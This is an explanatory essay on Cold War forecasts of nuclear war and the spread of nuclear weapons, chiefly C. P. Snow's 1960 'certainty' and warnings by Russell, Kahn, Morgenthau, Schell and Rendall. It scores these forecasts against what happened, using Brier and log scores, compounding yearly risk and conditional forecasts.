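# Cold War predictions of nuclear war and proliferation, and how they turned out

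## What happened, and how a forecast is scored

Between 1945 and the end of the Cold War in 1991, many scientists, strategists and statesmen predicted that nuclear war was close to certain or that nuclear weapons would soon spread to dozens of states. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and nine states have nuclear weapons today. People who doubt that anyone can forecast catastrophe often cite the gap between those warnings and the outcome, and sceptics have lately cited it as a reason to discount warnings of disaster from artificial intelligence. How much the gap proves depends on what the forecasters said and on how one scores a forecast once the outcome is known.

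### The outcomes

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later. Latif (2026), in *Nagasaki marks 81st anniversary of US atomic bombing amid rising geopolitical tensions*, puts the dead at about 140,000 in Hiroshima by the end of that year and 74,000 in Nagasaki. No other place had suffered a nuclear attack by the time Nagasaki held its memorial ceremony in August 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nagasaki warns of risk of nuclear war 81 years after A-bomb* (2026).

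"Nuclear use" here means the explosion of a nuclear weapon against a military or civilian target. This excludes more than 2,000 test explosions, as well as accidents without a nuclear yield, such as the 1966 mid-air collision that scattered four American hydrogen bombs around the Spanish village of Palomares. It also excludes conventional strikes with missiles that can carry nuclear warheads, such as Russia's use of the Oreshnik against Ukraine.

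A "nuclear state" is a state that possesses nuclear weapons, whether or not it has declared or tested them. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), count nine such states in January 2026, with a total of about 12,187 warheads. The test years and warhead estimates below are also theirs. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but historians usually date its first ones to around the Six-Day War of 1967.

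| State | First test, or presumed first weapon | Warheads, January 2026 (estimate) | What became of the weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 5,042 | Keeps them |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 1949 | 5,420 | Keeps them |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 225 | Keeps them |
| France | 1960 | 370 | Keeps them |
| China | 1964 | 620 | Keeps them |
| Israel | About 1967 (presumed weapon) | 90 | Keeps them, undeclared |
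| India | 1974 | 190 | Keeps them |
| South Africa | About 1979 (presumed weapon) | 0 | Built six; decided in 1989 to dismantle them |
| Kazakhstan | 1991 (inherited) | 0 | Last warheads left for Russia in 1995 |
| Ukraine | 1991 (inherited) | 0 | Last warheads left for Russia in 1996 |
| Belarus | 1991 (inherited) | 0 | Last warheads left for Russia in 1996 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 | Keeps them |
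| North Korea | 2006 | 60 | Keeps them |

Ten states have built nuclear weapons, and one of those states later gave them up. Whether Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan should also count is disputed, because thousands of Soviet warheads were on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up, but Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Even if all three are included and every suspected weapon is counted as real, there have never been more than twelve nuclear states at one time. In 1963, John F. Kennedy thought there could be fifteen to twenty-five in the 1970s.

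The dates are less certain than they look because, unlike a test, the assembly of a first weapon is usually not public. India called its explosion of 1974 peaceful and did not declare itself a nuclear power until 1998. Pakistan could probably assemble a weapon some years before it tested one. South Africa never carried out a confirmed test, though a flash that an American satellite recorded over the southern ocean in September 1979 may have been one. Its government admitted to the programme only in 1993, so anyone who scored a proliferation forecast in 1990 from public information would have left South Africa out.

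No state joined or left the list in 2025 or 2026, though events in both years made the definitions somewhat harder to apply. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that Kristensen and Korda assess to have nuclear missions. India used conventional weapons, and both governments took deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional. Belarus has said since December 2024 that it hosts dozens of Russian nuclear weapons. As of January 2026, Kristensen and Korda had found no conclusive public evidence of the warheads. Even if the warheads arrived, Belarus would not become a nuclear state again as long as Russia kept control of them. Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Türkiye are not counted as nuclear states either, because the American bombs they host stay in American custody.

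Future disputes over which countries have nuclear weapons are most likely to involve Iran. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and began attacking the country again on 28 February 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, says Iran has 972 pounds (about 441 kilograms) of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade, which is 90%. Its inspectors have been unable to verify that stockpile since the June 2025 bombing. Stephen N R, in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*, reported that Iran had also raised the prospect of enriching to 90%. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, has said that the material could yield as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them, but that this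 does not mean Iran has one. He is describing nuclear capability, the means to build a weapon within a few years. Many states have had that capability without going on to build a weapon, and many of the problems with Cold War proliferation forecasts come from treating capability and possession as the same thing.

### What makes a forecast scorable

To be scored, a prediction needs a defined event, a deadline and a probability, along with any condition it depends on. Suppose someone had written in 1960 that nuclear war was coming unless mankind changed course. No outcome could have shown the writer to be wrong, because a war that had not come by 1970 might still come by 1990, and mankind is always changing course in some way.

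The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has collected and scored political experts' forecasts for four decades, uses a "clairvoyance test" to check that a question is clearly defined. A question passes if a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what the words mean. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 of how likely various countries were to declare officially that they had nuclear weapons, backed by at least one verifiable test explosion. Under that wording, neither Israel nor South Africa has ever counted as a nuclear power, though both would under a definition based on possession. A forecaster who gave Israel a 95% chance would therefore score badly under the first definition and well under the second. The researchers also allow for complaints that they had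 not made clear what a formally declared nuclear power was, and they check how much the scores change when they recode the disputed cases.

A deadline matters because risk accumulates. If the chance of an event is p in each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is

1 − (1 − p)^T.

Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, which compounds to a cumulative risk of 63.4% over a century. People who do the sum in their heads tend to mistakenly add the yearly chances and get 100%, or average them and get 1% for the whole century.

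A related mistake is to judge a situation dangerous and give it nearly the same probability of disaster whatever the period. Tetlock and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives 50% for five years, 60% for ten and 60% for twenty-five. If the danger stayed constant at 50% per five years, the probability over twenty-five years would be 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%. A forecaster who means 60% must therefore believe that the danger will fall steeply after the first few years, and ought to say why. A Cold War writer who called war "likely" without giving a date could have been making a modest claim or an extreme one, depending on the period he or she had in mind.

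Many of the famous warnings included no number either. Kennedy, for example, spoke of a possibility, which could mean a 5% chance or a 60% chance. Anyone scoring such a remark has to choose a figure for the speaker, and the fair way to do that is to try a range of figures and see whether the verdict changes.

### Conditional and self-defeating forecasts

A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition holds. For example, an analyst in 1960 might have given an 80% chance of nuclear use before 1970 if the United States and the Soviet Union had signed no treaty restricting nuclear tests by the end of 1964. They signed one in 1963, so the forecast would not be scored, because nobody observed what would have happened without a treaty. Had they not signed one, the forecast would be scored like any other 80% forecast.

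The condition must therefore pass the clairvoyance test as strictly as the event. If the condition is as vague as "if the arms race continues", a forecaster whose prediction failed can reply that the race slowed, a critic can reply that it did not, and both can find data to support them. Popular lists of failed predictions are often unfair to forecasters in the opposite way, by leaving out the condition and quoting only the rest.

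A self-defeating forecast is a warning that helps to prevent what it predicts. For example, a president might hear that twenty countries will soon have the bomb and push for a treaty that helps keep the number lower. Ordinary scoring rules would count this forecast as a failure because they compare the stated probability with what happened, without adjusting for what would have happened if nobody had listened. One can read such a warning as a conditional forecast, with the unstated condition that people carry on as before.

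That reading is generous, and without evidence it would excuse every alarm that proved false. Anyone who makes this claim needs some evidence that people in power heard the warning, that they acted on it and would not otherwise have acted, and that the action made a difference. Alarm also does not always lead to safety. Tetlock and colleagues observe that states which come to see nuclear peace as fragile may back disarmament and efforts against proliferation, but may also speed up their own weapons programmes, in which case the warning would help bring about what it predicted.

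### The Brier score and the log score

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the simpler of the two common scoring rules in 1950, for weather forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The other rule, the log score, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect forecast also scores 0 under this rule, but there is no upper limit.

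For an event that did not happen, such as a nuclear war by some past deadline, the scores come out as follows.

| Stated probability of the event | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | Infinite |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

In the 99% row, the Brier score is 0.99 squared, or 0.98. The forecaster gave peace a probability of 0.01, so the log score is minus the natural logarithm of 0.01, or 4.61. If the forecast rises from 99% to 100%, the Brier score only increases from 0.98 to 1, but the log score goes from 4.61 to infinity because the forecaster gave no chance to what actually happened. In 1960 the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow spoke of nuclear explosions within ten years as a certainty if the arms race went on. Taken literally, that is a 100% forecast, which risks an infinite log score.

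Under both rules, forecasters get the best score on average by stating the probability they really believe. Suppose a physicist thinks the chance of war is 10% but announces 90% to alarm people. Given what the physicist believes, the expected Brier score is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.81, or 0.73, compared with 0.09 for announcing 10%. The physicist may still find the exaggeration worthwhile if it persuades governments to act, but it then has to count as advocacy, and it will look bad as a forecast.

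An evaluation should also weigh false alarms, meaning predictions of events that then did not happen, against the alarms that were right. Someone who predicts that every country will get nuclear weapons will correctly predict every new nuclear state. Averaging the scores over the whole set of forecasts reveals the flaw in this strategy, because each country that did not get them adds a penalty.

### What one non-event can teach

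Most of the famous nuclear warnings concern a single event that did not occur. Comparing the probability each forecaster gave to that outcome shows exactly how much information it provides.

If one forecaster puts the chance of war at 99% and another puts it at 10%, they give peace a 1% and a 90% chance. Peace is therefore 90 times as likely under the second forecast as under the first. If no war comes, someone who initially trusted the two equally, and was sure that one of them had the right figure, should be about 99% confident that it was the second.

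Now replace the 99% forecaster with someone who had said 1%. The probabilities for peace are 0.99 and 0.90, and the ratio is 1.1 to 1. The same onlooker moves from 50% to about 52%. Peace refutes certainty, and it has very little to say about the choice between small probabilities. (The log scores contain the same comparison. The gap between 4.61 and 0.11 is the logarithm of 90, and the gap between 0.11 and 0.01 is, allowing for rounding, the logarithm of 1.1.)

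It would take about 47 separate non-events of this kind to favour a 1% forecast over a 10% forecast as strongly as a single one favours 10% over 99%. A single war would shift the evidence much faster in the other direction, favouring the 10% forecast over the 1% forecast by 10 to 1. Someone who gave a one-in-ten chance of nuclear war in the 1960s can fairly say that events have not proved them wrong.

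Eighty-one years hold more information than one decade. If the chance of nuclear use had been a steady 10% a year since 1945, the probability of 81 years without it would have been 0.9^81, or about 1 in 5,000. At 1% a year it would have been 44%, and at 0.1% a year 92%. The record is therefore more than 2,000 times as likely at 1% as at 10%, but only about twice as likely at 0.1% as at 1%. These calculations assume that the danger was the same every year, which nobody believes. If the chance of nuclear war had been 30% in one year and zero in all the others, the probability of avoiding it would still have been 70%.

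## C. P. Snow's certainty of 1960

Charles Percy Snow (1905–1980) earned a doctorate at Cambridge and researched the structure of molecules there before turning to novels and government work. During the Second World War he organised scientists for Britain's Ministry of Labour, and he remained an official until about 1959. Time's *Two Western Cultures* rated him the most knowledgeable British novelist on science and politics at the top level. He knew many of the people who had worked on the bomb, though he had not worked on it himself.

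Snow gave his speech *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science* on 27 December 1960 at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in New York. The association's journal, *Science*, printed it a month later. Snow argued that scientists cannot hand over their inventions and leave the consequences to politicians. They know some things more directly than other people do, he said, and that knowledge gives them a duty to speak up. Nuclear weapons were his "most obvious example". The forecast takes up only a few paragraphs, but its place in the argument helps to explain why he spoke of certainty, since the duty to speak up is much stronger when scientists know something than when they only suspect it.

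### The either-or

When Snow spoke, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had not tested a nuclear weapon for two years. They had been negotiating a test ban in Geneva since October 1958, as the Federation of American Scientists noted in its newsletter that autumn. France did not join the pause and exploded its third test bomb in the Algerian Sahara on the day of the speech.

Snow described two possible futures. In the first, governments accept restrictions on nuclear arms, beginning "just as a token" with an agreement to stop tests. He admitted that this course carried risks and that the United States would not get the "99.9 percent" security it had been asking for. In the second, governments reach no agreement on tests, the arms race between the superpowers accelerates, and other countries join in. Within six years at the most, China and "several other states" have a stock of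 bombs. His next sentence, "Within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off," made the speech famous.

Snow called the first future a finite risk and the second "a certainty of disaster", and added that he was speaking as responsibly as he could. Later critics tend to quote only the certainty. *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter* (Mueller, 2018), for example, does not mention that Snow presented two alternatives.

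### Scoring the separate claims

Earlier in the speech Snow made a claim about nuclear capability that did not depend on any treaty. He said physical scientists could work out how many people a country would need to equip itself with fission and fusion bombs, and that for "a dozen or more states" it would take perhaps six years or less. Most of the states he had in mind never tried to build a bomb, so the best available check is how long it took the ones that did.

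Six years was a reasonable guess for fission bombs. The Soviet Union took four years from the start of its full-scale programme in 1945, Britain a little under six from its decision in 1947, and France just over five from a decision of late 1954. China took nearly ten, despite early Soviet help, and Israel took about nine from the start of work on its reactor. If Snow meant fission and fusion bombs together, his estimate was too short, because none of the first five nuclear states developed both within six years of starting. He also told his audience that even well-informed people always exaggerate how long such programmes take, but that claim proved unreliable in the decades that followed.

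His claim about possession had a deadline at the end of 1966. He was right about China, which tested its first bomb in October 1964. It had carried out five tests by the deadline, one of them with a warhead on a missile.

The "several other states" are harder to find. France had a working force of nuclear bombers by 1964, but it had tested its first bomb ten months before Snow spoke, so it was hardly a country that joined in afterwards. Israel came close. In the same weeks as the speech, the Federation of American Scientists reported an Israeli assurance that a large reactor then under construction was for peaceful uses only. That reactor, at Dimona, later supplied the plutonium for Israel's weapons, and the usual date for the first of them, around June 1967, falls about six months after Snow's deadline. India did not test until 1974. A generous scorer who counts France and forgives Israel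 the six months gets to two other states, and a strict one gets to none. (One could also count the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain among the "other states", but that would make the forecast true on the day he made it.)

The claim about explosions had a deadline at the end of 1970. By then no country had used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, but Snow's prediction was not limited to war. He had said that some of the weapons would blow up "through accident, or folly, or madness", and that the motive did not matter. An accidental nuclear explosion at an air base would have proved him right. Test explosions do not count, because countries were already testing and Snow was warning of a disaster still to come.

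### Palomares and Thule

Two accidents in the 1960s came closest to fulfilling the forecast. On 17 January 1966 an American B-52 bomber collided with its refuelling tanker above the Spanish village of Palomares, killing seven airmen. Four hydrogen bombs fell from the wreck. One came down nearly intact on land and another sank in the Mediterranean, where the US Navy took 80 days to recover it. The conventional explosives in the other two went off when they hit the ground, scattering plutonium over fields and houses. American crews dug up about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation and shipped it to South Carolina.

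On 21 January 1968 another B-52 caught fire near Thule air base in Greenland. The crew bailed out, and one died. The aircraft crashed on the sea ice with four hydrogen bombs aboard, and the conventional explosive in all four detonated, again spreading plutonium.

Neither accident produced a nuclear yield. In these weapons, the conventional explosive surrounding the fissile core has to go off at many points almost simultaneously to squeeze the core evenly. A crash sets the explosive off at one point, which tears the core apart instead. American designers worked to make their weapons "one-point safe", and eventually adopted a standard that allowed at most a one-in-a-million chance of a significant nuclear yield from such a detonation. The explosive went off in six bombs at Palomares and Thule. If all six met the standard, the chance of a nuclear explosion was at most about six in a million.

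These accidents did not fulfill Snow's forecast, although the bombs blew up within his ten years. By "a certainty of disaster" he plainly meant a nuclear explosion, and contaminated farmland is a much smaller event. The bombs were also American, whereas "those bombs" in his sentence most naturally refers to the new stocks of China and the other states. The accidents are better evidence for the worry behind the forecast, that large numbers of weapons in constant motion will sometimes crash and burn. They also led to changes that lowered the danger. After Thule, the United States stopped keeping bombers in the air with nuclear weapons on board.

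### Whether his condition was met

On 5 August 1963, less than three years after the speech, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow. The treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows them underground if no radioactive debris spreads beyond the borders of the testing state.

The treaty was an agreement on nuclear tests, but it did not stop them. Both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground. France and China refused to sign. The American stockpile grew from about 18,600 warheads in 1960 to a peak of about 31,000 in 1967. The Soviet stockpile, by later estimates, grew from about 1,600 in 1960 to about 11,600 in 1970.

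There is a good case for giving the forecast no score, because its condition was not met. Snow's dangerous future begins with the words "There is no agreement on tests", which stopped being true when the Partial Test Ban Treaty was signed in August 1963. The treaty did not ban all tests, but Snow had asked only for a token to start with.

The case that the forecast was false starts from Snow's argument, which depended on the number of weapons and the number of states that owned them. Moving the tests underground reduced neither. The superpowers had far more warheads in 1970 than in 1960, and China had joined them as a nuclear power. The process that Snow's argument relied on therefore continued for the full ten years, and no disaster came. Snow had also specified "the stopping of nuclear tests", and tests had not stopped. The 1960s were so close to the future he feared that excusing the forecast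 because its condition failed would be very lenient. If the forecast was false and "certainty" is taken literally, Snow gets the infinite log score.

Snow's either-or was flawed because it left out what actually happened: a limited treaty, a continuing arms race, and one or two new nuclear states. His claim about explosions is probably void as a conditional forecast, because the condition he stated was not fully met. The argument behind it is still significantly weakened, since most of what he said would lead to disaster happened without causing one.

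Snow himself did not keep to the same condition. In answer to a magazine's questions about the Cold War, Snow (1962) wrote that either the two sides' objectives were negotiable or "the alternative is nuclear war", and he then called for some sort of nuclear disarmament. If nuclear disarmament had been the condition in 1960, the treaty of 1963 would clearly not have met it.

There is also little evidence that the speech was a self-defeating forecast. The governments concerned had been negotiating a test ban for more than two years when Snow gave it, and public alarm over radioactive fallout was already pushing them towards an agreement.

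A later warning by Snow is easier to check against events. Time's *A State of Siege* (1968) reports a lecture in Missouri in which he said the world might be moving into large-scale famine, "perhaps in ten years". He predicted a major catastrophe before 2000, with the rich countries "surrounded by a sea of famine", unless three great efforts were under way by then. Rich countries had to give perhaps 20% of their national product in aid for fifteen years, poor countries had to grow food more efficiently, and population growth had to slow everywhere.

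Official aid stayed below 1% of the rich countries' income, so this time Snow's condition for disaster was met. World population passed six billion in 1999, much as demographers had expected, and famines killed large numbers of people in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and North Korea. But food production grew faster than population, and the sea of famine never came. Addeke Boerma, then head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, was much more accurate when he told Time that high-yield grains would prevent mass famine. Snow was more tentative about famine than he had been about the bomb, using a "may" and a "perhaps" that were absent from his 1960 prediction.

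### The statistical argument

Snow said that if enough states make enough nuclear weapons, some of the weapons are going to blow up, and that scientists know this "with the certainty of statistical truth". He did not estimate the chance in any one year. Casey (1971), reviewing a collection of Snow's essays for The Spectator, complained that the word "statistically" gave an illusory air of precision to Snow's remarks on scientists' religion and politics, and the same complaint applies to his nuclear prediction.

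The missing figure can be calculated from the cumulative-risk formula, 1 − (1 − f)^T, where f is here a constant yearly chance of at least one nuclear explosion, accidental or deliberate, excluding tests. If 99% is a modest reading of "certainty" and T is 10, then (1 − f)^10 = 0.01. The tenth root of 0.01 is about 0.63, so Snow's prediction required a yearly chance of about 37%. A yearly chance of 1% gives a ten-year figure of 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%.

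| Chance in each year | Chance within ten years | Years until the chance reaches 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | About 4,600 |
| 1% | 9.6% | About 460 |
| 10% | 65% | 44 |
| 37% | 99% | 10 |

Snow's premise is compatible with every row of this table. Someone can accept that a bomb must go off sooner or later and still expect to wait more than four centuries. Whether "sooner or later" means "within ten years" depends entirely on the size of f, which cannot be determined from statistics alone.

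His instinct about numbers of weapons was sounder. An average of 30,000 nuclear weapons in the world through the 1960s would make 300,000 weapon-years over the decade. If each weapon had a one-in-65,000 chance of exploding in a given year, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one explosion in ten years would be 99%. A danger that would seem negligible for a single bomb becomes almost certain for the world. But if each weapon's annual chance were one in a million, the figure would fall to 26%, and at one in ten million, to 3%. Nobody in 1960 could measure such small chances well enough to choose between them.

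Even "sooner or later", an explosion is certain only if the danger persists. If the yearly chance starts at 1% and then shrinks by a twentieth each year, because of better locks, safer designs or calmer politics, the total chance of an explosion never rises above about 18%. Snow could therefore be certain about the distant future only by assuming that people would not learn to handle the weapons much more safely, and he gave no argument for that assumption.

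Snow's condition plainly held for the roughly two years and seven months between the speech and the signing of the treaty. If the danger had been 37% a year throughout, the chance of getting through that period without an explosion would have been about 30%. The absence of one is therefore weak evidence even against a danger as high as Snow needed, and weaker still if he expected the danger to start low and climb as more states acquired bombs.

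His case for a treaty also relied heavily on certainty. "Between a risk and a certainty, a sane man does not hesitate", he told the meeting. If disaster is certain without an agreement, nobody has to estimate how dangerous the agreement itself might be. If there is instead a 10% chance of a nuclear explosion within a decade, the case depends on how likely the Soviet Union was to cheat, how much that would matter, and how far a test ban would reduce the 10%. The case may well still hold, since a 10% chance is reason enough to accept considerable risks to reduce it.

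## Other predictions of nuclear war, 1945 to 1985

Most of the other well-known warnings of nuclear war had longer deadlines than Snow's ten years, or none. Albert Einstein, for example, wrote in 1946 that mankind was drifting "toward unparalleled catastrophe", but he did not say when it would happen.

Six predictions from the period are specific enough to compare with events. George Orwell made the earliest in 1947, in an essay for *The Future of Socialism*, a series in the American magazine *Partisan Review*. The philosopher Bertrand Russell made one in his 1950 essay *The Future of Mankind* and another in *The Last Essay*, a manuscript he wrote in 1967 at the age of 95. The other three, all quoted by Mueller, come from Herman Kahn, a strategist who had studied nuclear war at the RAND Corporation; Hans Morgenthau, the best-known realist scholar of international relations; and Jonathan Schell,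 a staff writer at *The New Yorker*.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Condition | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orwell, 1947 | "Odds against the survival of civilization" | None | "The next few hundred years" | Still open |
| Russell, 1950 | Human extinction, barbarism or world government | "Unless something quite unforeseeable occurs" | End of 2000 | False |
| Kahn, 1960 | "Most unlikely" that the world could live with the arms race | The arms race stays uncontrolled | "Decades" | Void, because the superpowers agreed limits in 1972 |
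| Russell, 1967 | "Practically certain" extermination of the human race | Another "serious war" | None | Still open, because no such war has happened |
| Morgenthau, 1979 | The world is moving "ineluctably" toward strategic nuclear war | None | None | Still open |
| Schell, 1982 | Mankind destroys itself or abolishes nuclear weapons | None | "Soon" | Too vague to score, though false on an ordinary reading |

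### Russell's three possibilities

Russell wrote in 1950 that one of three things would happen before the end of the century: human life would end, mankind would return to barbarism after a catastrophic fall in population, or a single government would unite the world and hold all the major weapons of war. The Japan Times (2016) notes that he saw world government as the only alternative to the other two.

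None of these outcomes had happened by the end of 2000. World population had more than doubled since Russell wrote, to about six billion. Eight states had nuclear weapons, and the United Nations, the nearest thing to a world government, had no nuclear weapons.

Russell did not claim to know which of the outcomes was most likely, so critics who quote the essay as a prediction of nuclear war are not quite right. Someone who thought world government 80% likely could have written the same sentence. Russell took world government seriously enough to propose, in the late 1940s, an alliance of countries powerful enough to tell Russia to join or face war. He was inclined to think that Russia would give in. If it refused, he thought the world might survive the war, provided it came soon, and emerge with the single government it needed. A peaceful union by 2000 would have made his forecast true without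 any nuclear war, so the essay does not show how likely he thought a war was.

The forecast also has an escape clause, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs". Read loosely, the clause makes the forecast impossible to refute, because if none of the outcomes occurred, something Russell did not foresee must have happened. On a fair reading, anyone who invokes the clause should be able to identify a particular development, show that it explains why none of the outcomes occurred, and show that a well-informed person in 1950 could not have foreseen it.

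UnHerd (2021) lists ten candidates, several of them jokes. One of the serious ones is the collapse of the Soviet Union, but that came in 1991, when about four-fifths of Russell's half-century had passed without a nuclear war, and in 1947 the American diplomat George Kennan had raised the possibility of a Soviet break-up. Another is mutual assured destruction, the prospect that each side would destroy the other. Three years before Russell's essay, Orwell had described a peace based on that kind of fear.

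UnHerd's most interesting candidate for explaining the peace is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer who in 1983 correctly judged a warning of an American attack to be a false alarm. Nobody in 1950 could have predicted Petrov himself, but they could have predicted that warning systems would sometimes fail and that the people watching them would sometimes notice. His decision can also explain only why war did not start that night.

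The forecast is therefore false, even with the clause. If Russell meant to leave a 1% chance for the unforeseeable, he gave his three outcomes a combined 99%, for a Brier score of 0.98 and a log score of 4.61. If he meant to leave 10%, the scores are 0.81 and 2.30, which are still bad.

Russell's later warnings are much harder to score. In February 1952 he declined a BBC producer's request for a forecast of the future because he was "not disposed to indulge in prophecy". According to McMaster University's *Man's Peril*, more than six million people heard his radio talk of that name in December 1954. He asked mankind to choose between giving up war and ending itself, but he gave no deadline. Russell (1961), in *Has Man a Future?*, described the nuclear age as one in which the human race "is living, and may soon be dying", where the words "may" and "soon" leave very little to check.

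Russell's 1967 prediction is bolder but depends on a war that has not happened. He presumably meant a general war between the superpowers rather than any serious war, since the Vietnam War was under way as he wrote. He added that "all competent authorities" admitted such a war would exterminate the human race. This was untrue when he wrote it, because Kahn had argued at length in 1960 that the United States could survive a nuclear war and recover from it.

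### Kahn, Morgenthau and Schell

Kahn warned of an arms race that nobody controlled, and for twelve years that fairly described the one under way. The superpowers signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963 but accepted no limits on their missiles until May 1972, when they concluded the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). These loose limits froze the number of missile launchers but allowed each missile to carry several warheads, and the world's stock of warheads kept growing, to a peak of about 70,000 in 1986. A strict judge could say that the race stayed uncontrolled for decades and the world survived, so Kahn was wrong.

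"Void" is still the better verdict, because from 1972 each superpower had agreed to limits on its most important weapons and could count the other's by satellite, which is roughly what people mean by arms control. The phrase Mueller quotes also leaves open what would happen if the world could not live with the arms race. The race might end in war or in governments agreeing to restrain it. If Kahn meant the second, his prediction was fairly good.

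Morgenthau said that nothing could be done to prevent a strategic nuclear war, which amounts to a probability of 100%. He said this to a former student, Francis Boyle, who later published the remark, and added that he did not expect to live to see the war. He died in 1980. If he meant a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, he was wrong, because the Soviet Union ceased to exist in 1991 without one. If he meant a strategic nuclear war between any states at any time, the forecast is still open, because even a war in 2150 would prove him right. He cannot have intended the forecast to help prevent the war, since he believed that nothing could.

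Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) differs from the other predictions because he expected disarmament. He wrote that people would soon either "sink into the final coma" or rise up and "cleanse the earth of nuclear weapons", and said he trusted and believed that they would get rid of the weapons. Mueller nevertheless includes this in a list of failed prophecies of doom. More than four decades later, neither outcome has occurred, although the number of warheads has fallen by more than 80% since its peak in 1986. Like Russell and Snow, Schell wrongly assumed that the situation could not simply go on.

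### The claim that deterrence must eventually fail

Near the end of his life, Russell wrote that people had to choose conciliation over destruction "not once, but throughout future ages until the sun grows cold". This points to a different kind of prediction. If every generation has to make the right choice, and each has some chance of getting it wrong, it seems that one of them eventually will.

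Rendall (2022) argues in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* that any event with some chance of happening in a given period is all but inevitable over enough periods. Deterrence has some chance of failing in any given year, he says, because it relies on every component working perfectly and on planners foreseeing every contingency. He concludes that a nuclear war will eventually happen if states keep their nuclear weapons and relations between them stay roughly as they are. That war might be small, but Rendall finds it no more plausible that states will keep every nuclear conflict limited than that they will avoid them all.

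Rendall anticipates the reply that people can control the danger of nuclear war in a way they cannot control asteroids. He points out that people also control murder, yet one can still be confident that a city with ten murders a year will have another within the decade. The historian Paul Schroeder objected in 1985 that luck alone had not kept the world from nuclear holocaust, since both sides had worked to avoid war. Rendall agrees that they had, but notes that aircraft still crash occasionally even though airlines owe their safety mostly to skill.

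This is close to what Snow called statistical truth, without the ten-year deadline. Leaving out the deadline makes the argument much more defensible, but it also means that no period of peace can refute it. If peace has lasted T years, a steady yearly risk of war of 0.05 divided by T would have given it about a 95% chance of lasting that long. For the 81 years since Nagasaki, that risk is about 0.06% a year. For a thousand years of peace, it would be 0.005% a year. War is certain in the long run at either rate, because both are above zero.

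The longer the peace lasts, the lower the risk that anyone can reasonably believe in, and the later the date at which war becomes likely. Rendall criticizes the strategists Kenneth Waltz and Lawrence Freedman for taking the absence of nuclear war since 1945 as evidence that deterrence is reliable. His criticism is reasonable, since a peace of that length would be unsurprising even at a risk of 1% a year. But the peace is evidence against higher risks, because a steady risk of more than about 3.6% a year would have had less than a 5% chance of producing 81 years without nuclear use.

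The argument could fail if the yearly risk keeps falling fast enough, which was also true of Snow's argument, or if nuclear weapons become obsolete or disappear before the war arrives. Rendall accepts that either could happen. He mentions new technology, space colonies that would survive a war on Earth, and the spread of the kind of stable peace that exists in Western Europe. He also says that disarmament would be feasible under an international government strong enough to enforce it, which was Russell's remedy in 1950. His claim is therefore a forecast of what happens "if nothing is done", and it follows almost by arithmetic if the yearly risk does not shrink towards zero.

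The main dispute is over the size of the risk. Rendall says that historical frequencies cannot settle it, but suggests that the annual risk is probably closer to one in a hundred than one in a million. In orders of magnitude, that means anything above one in ten thousand. The chance of war reaches 50% after 69 years at one in a hundred, and after about 6,900 years at one in ten thousand. Rendall quotes Joseph Nye's 1986 remark that, over eight thousand years, mankind may have other concerns than nuclear war and will probably have colonies in space. Calling nuclear war "inevitable" gives reason for urgency if the wait is likely to be decades, but little if it is likely to be millennia. Rendall's comparison with murders and air crashes does not help much here, because the frequency of those events is known.

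Rendall also argues that if the yearly risk of nuclear war is low, each government can reasonably leave the problem to the next one until the war happens. If the war will probably come after everyone now alive has died, people today get most of the benefits of deterrence, while later generations suffer most of the expected harm.

### Mueller's collection of failures

Mueller has collected more than seventy failed predictions about nuclear weapons, and Steven Pinker has used the collection to argue against alarm about artificial intelligence. *Atomic Obsession* (Mueller 2010) opens with a sample. Mueller says his main aim is to help readers sleep better by showing how often people have wrongly expected a nuclear disaster. The sample includes predictions by Snow, Kahn and Morgenthau, though he does not name them there. He also quotes warnings about the spread of nuclear weapons, such as analysts'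 claim, repeated for decades, that Germany and Japan would soon have them.

Some of his examples are clearer failures than the famous ones. In 1974 a scientist suggested that people would have to expect a nuclear explosion that killed many people "once every four or five years". This prediction can be tested without a deadline because it gives a rate. If such explosions came at random, once every five years on average, the chance of having none from 1974 to 2026 would be e^(−52/5), or about 1 in 33,000. Before China's first nuclear test, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency said that nuclear war would become "almost inevitable" once China had the bomb. China tested one in 1964, and there has been no such war in the more than sixty years since. He gave no date, but few people would blame a nuclear war that broke out tomorrow on that test.

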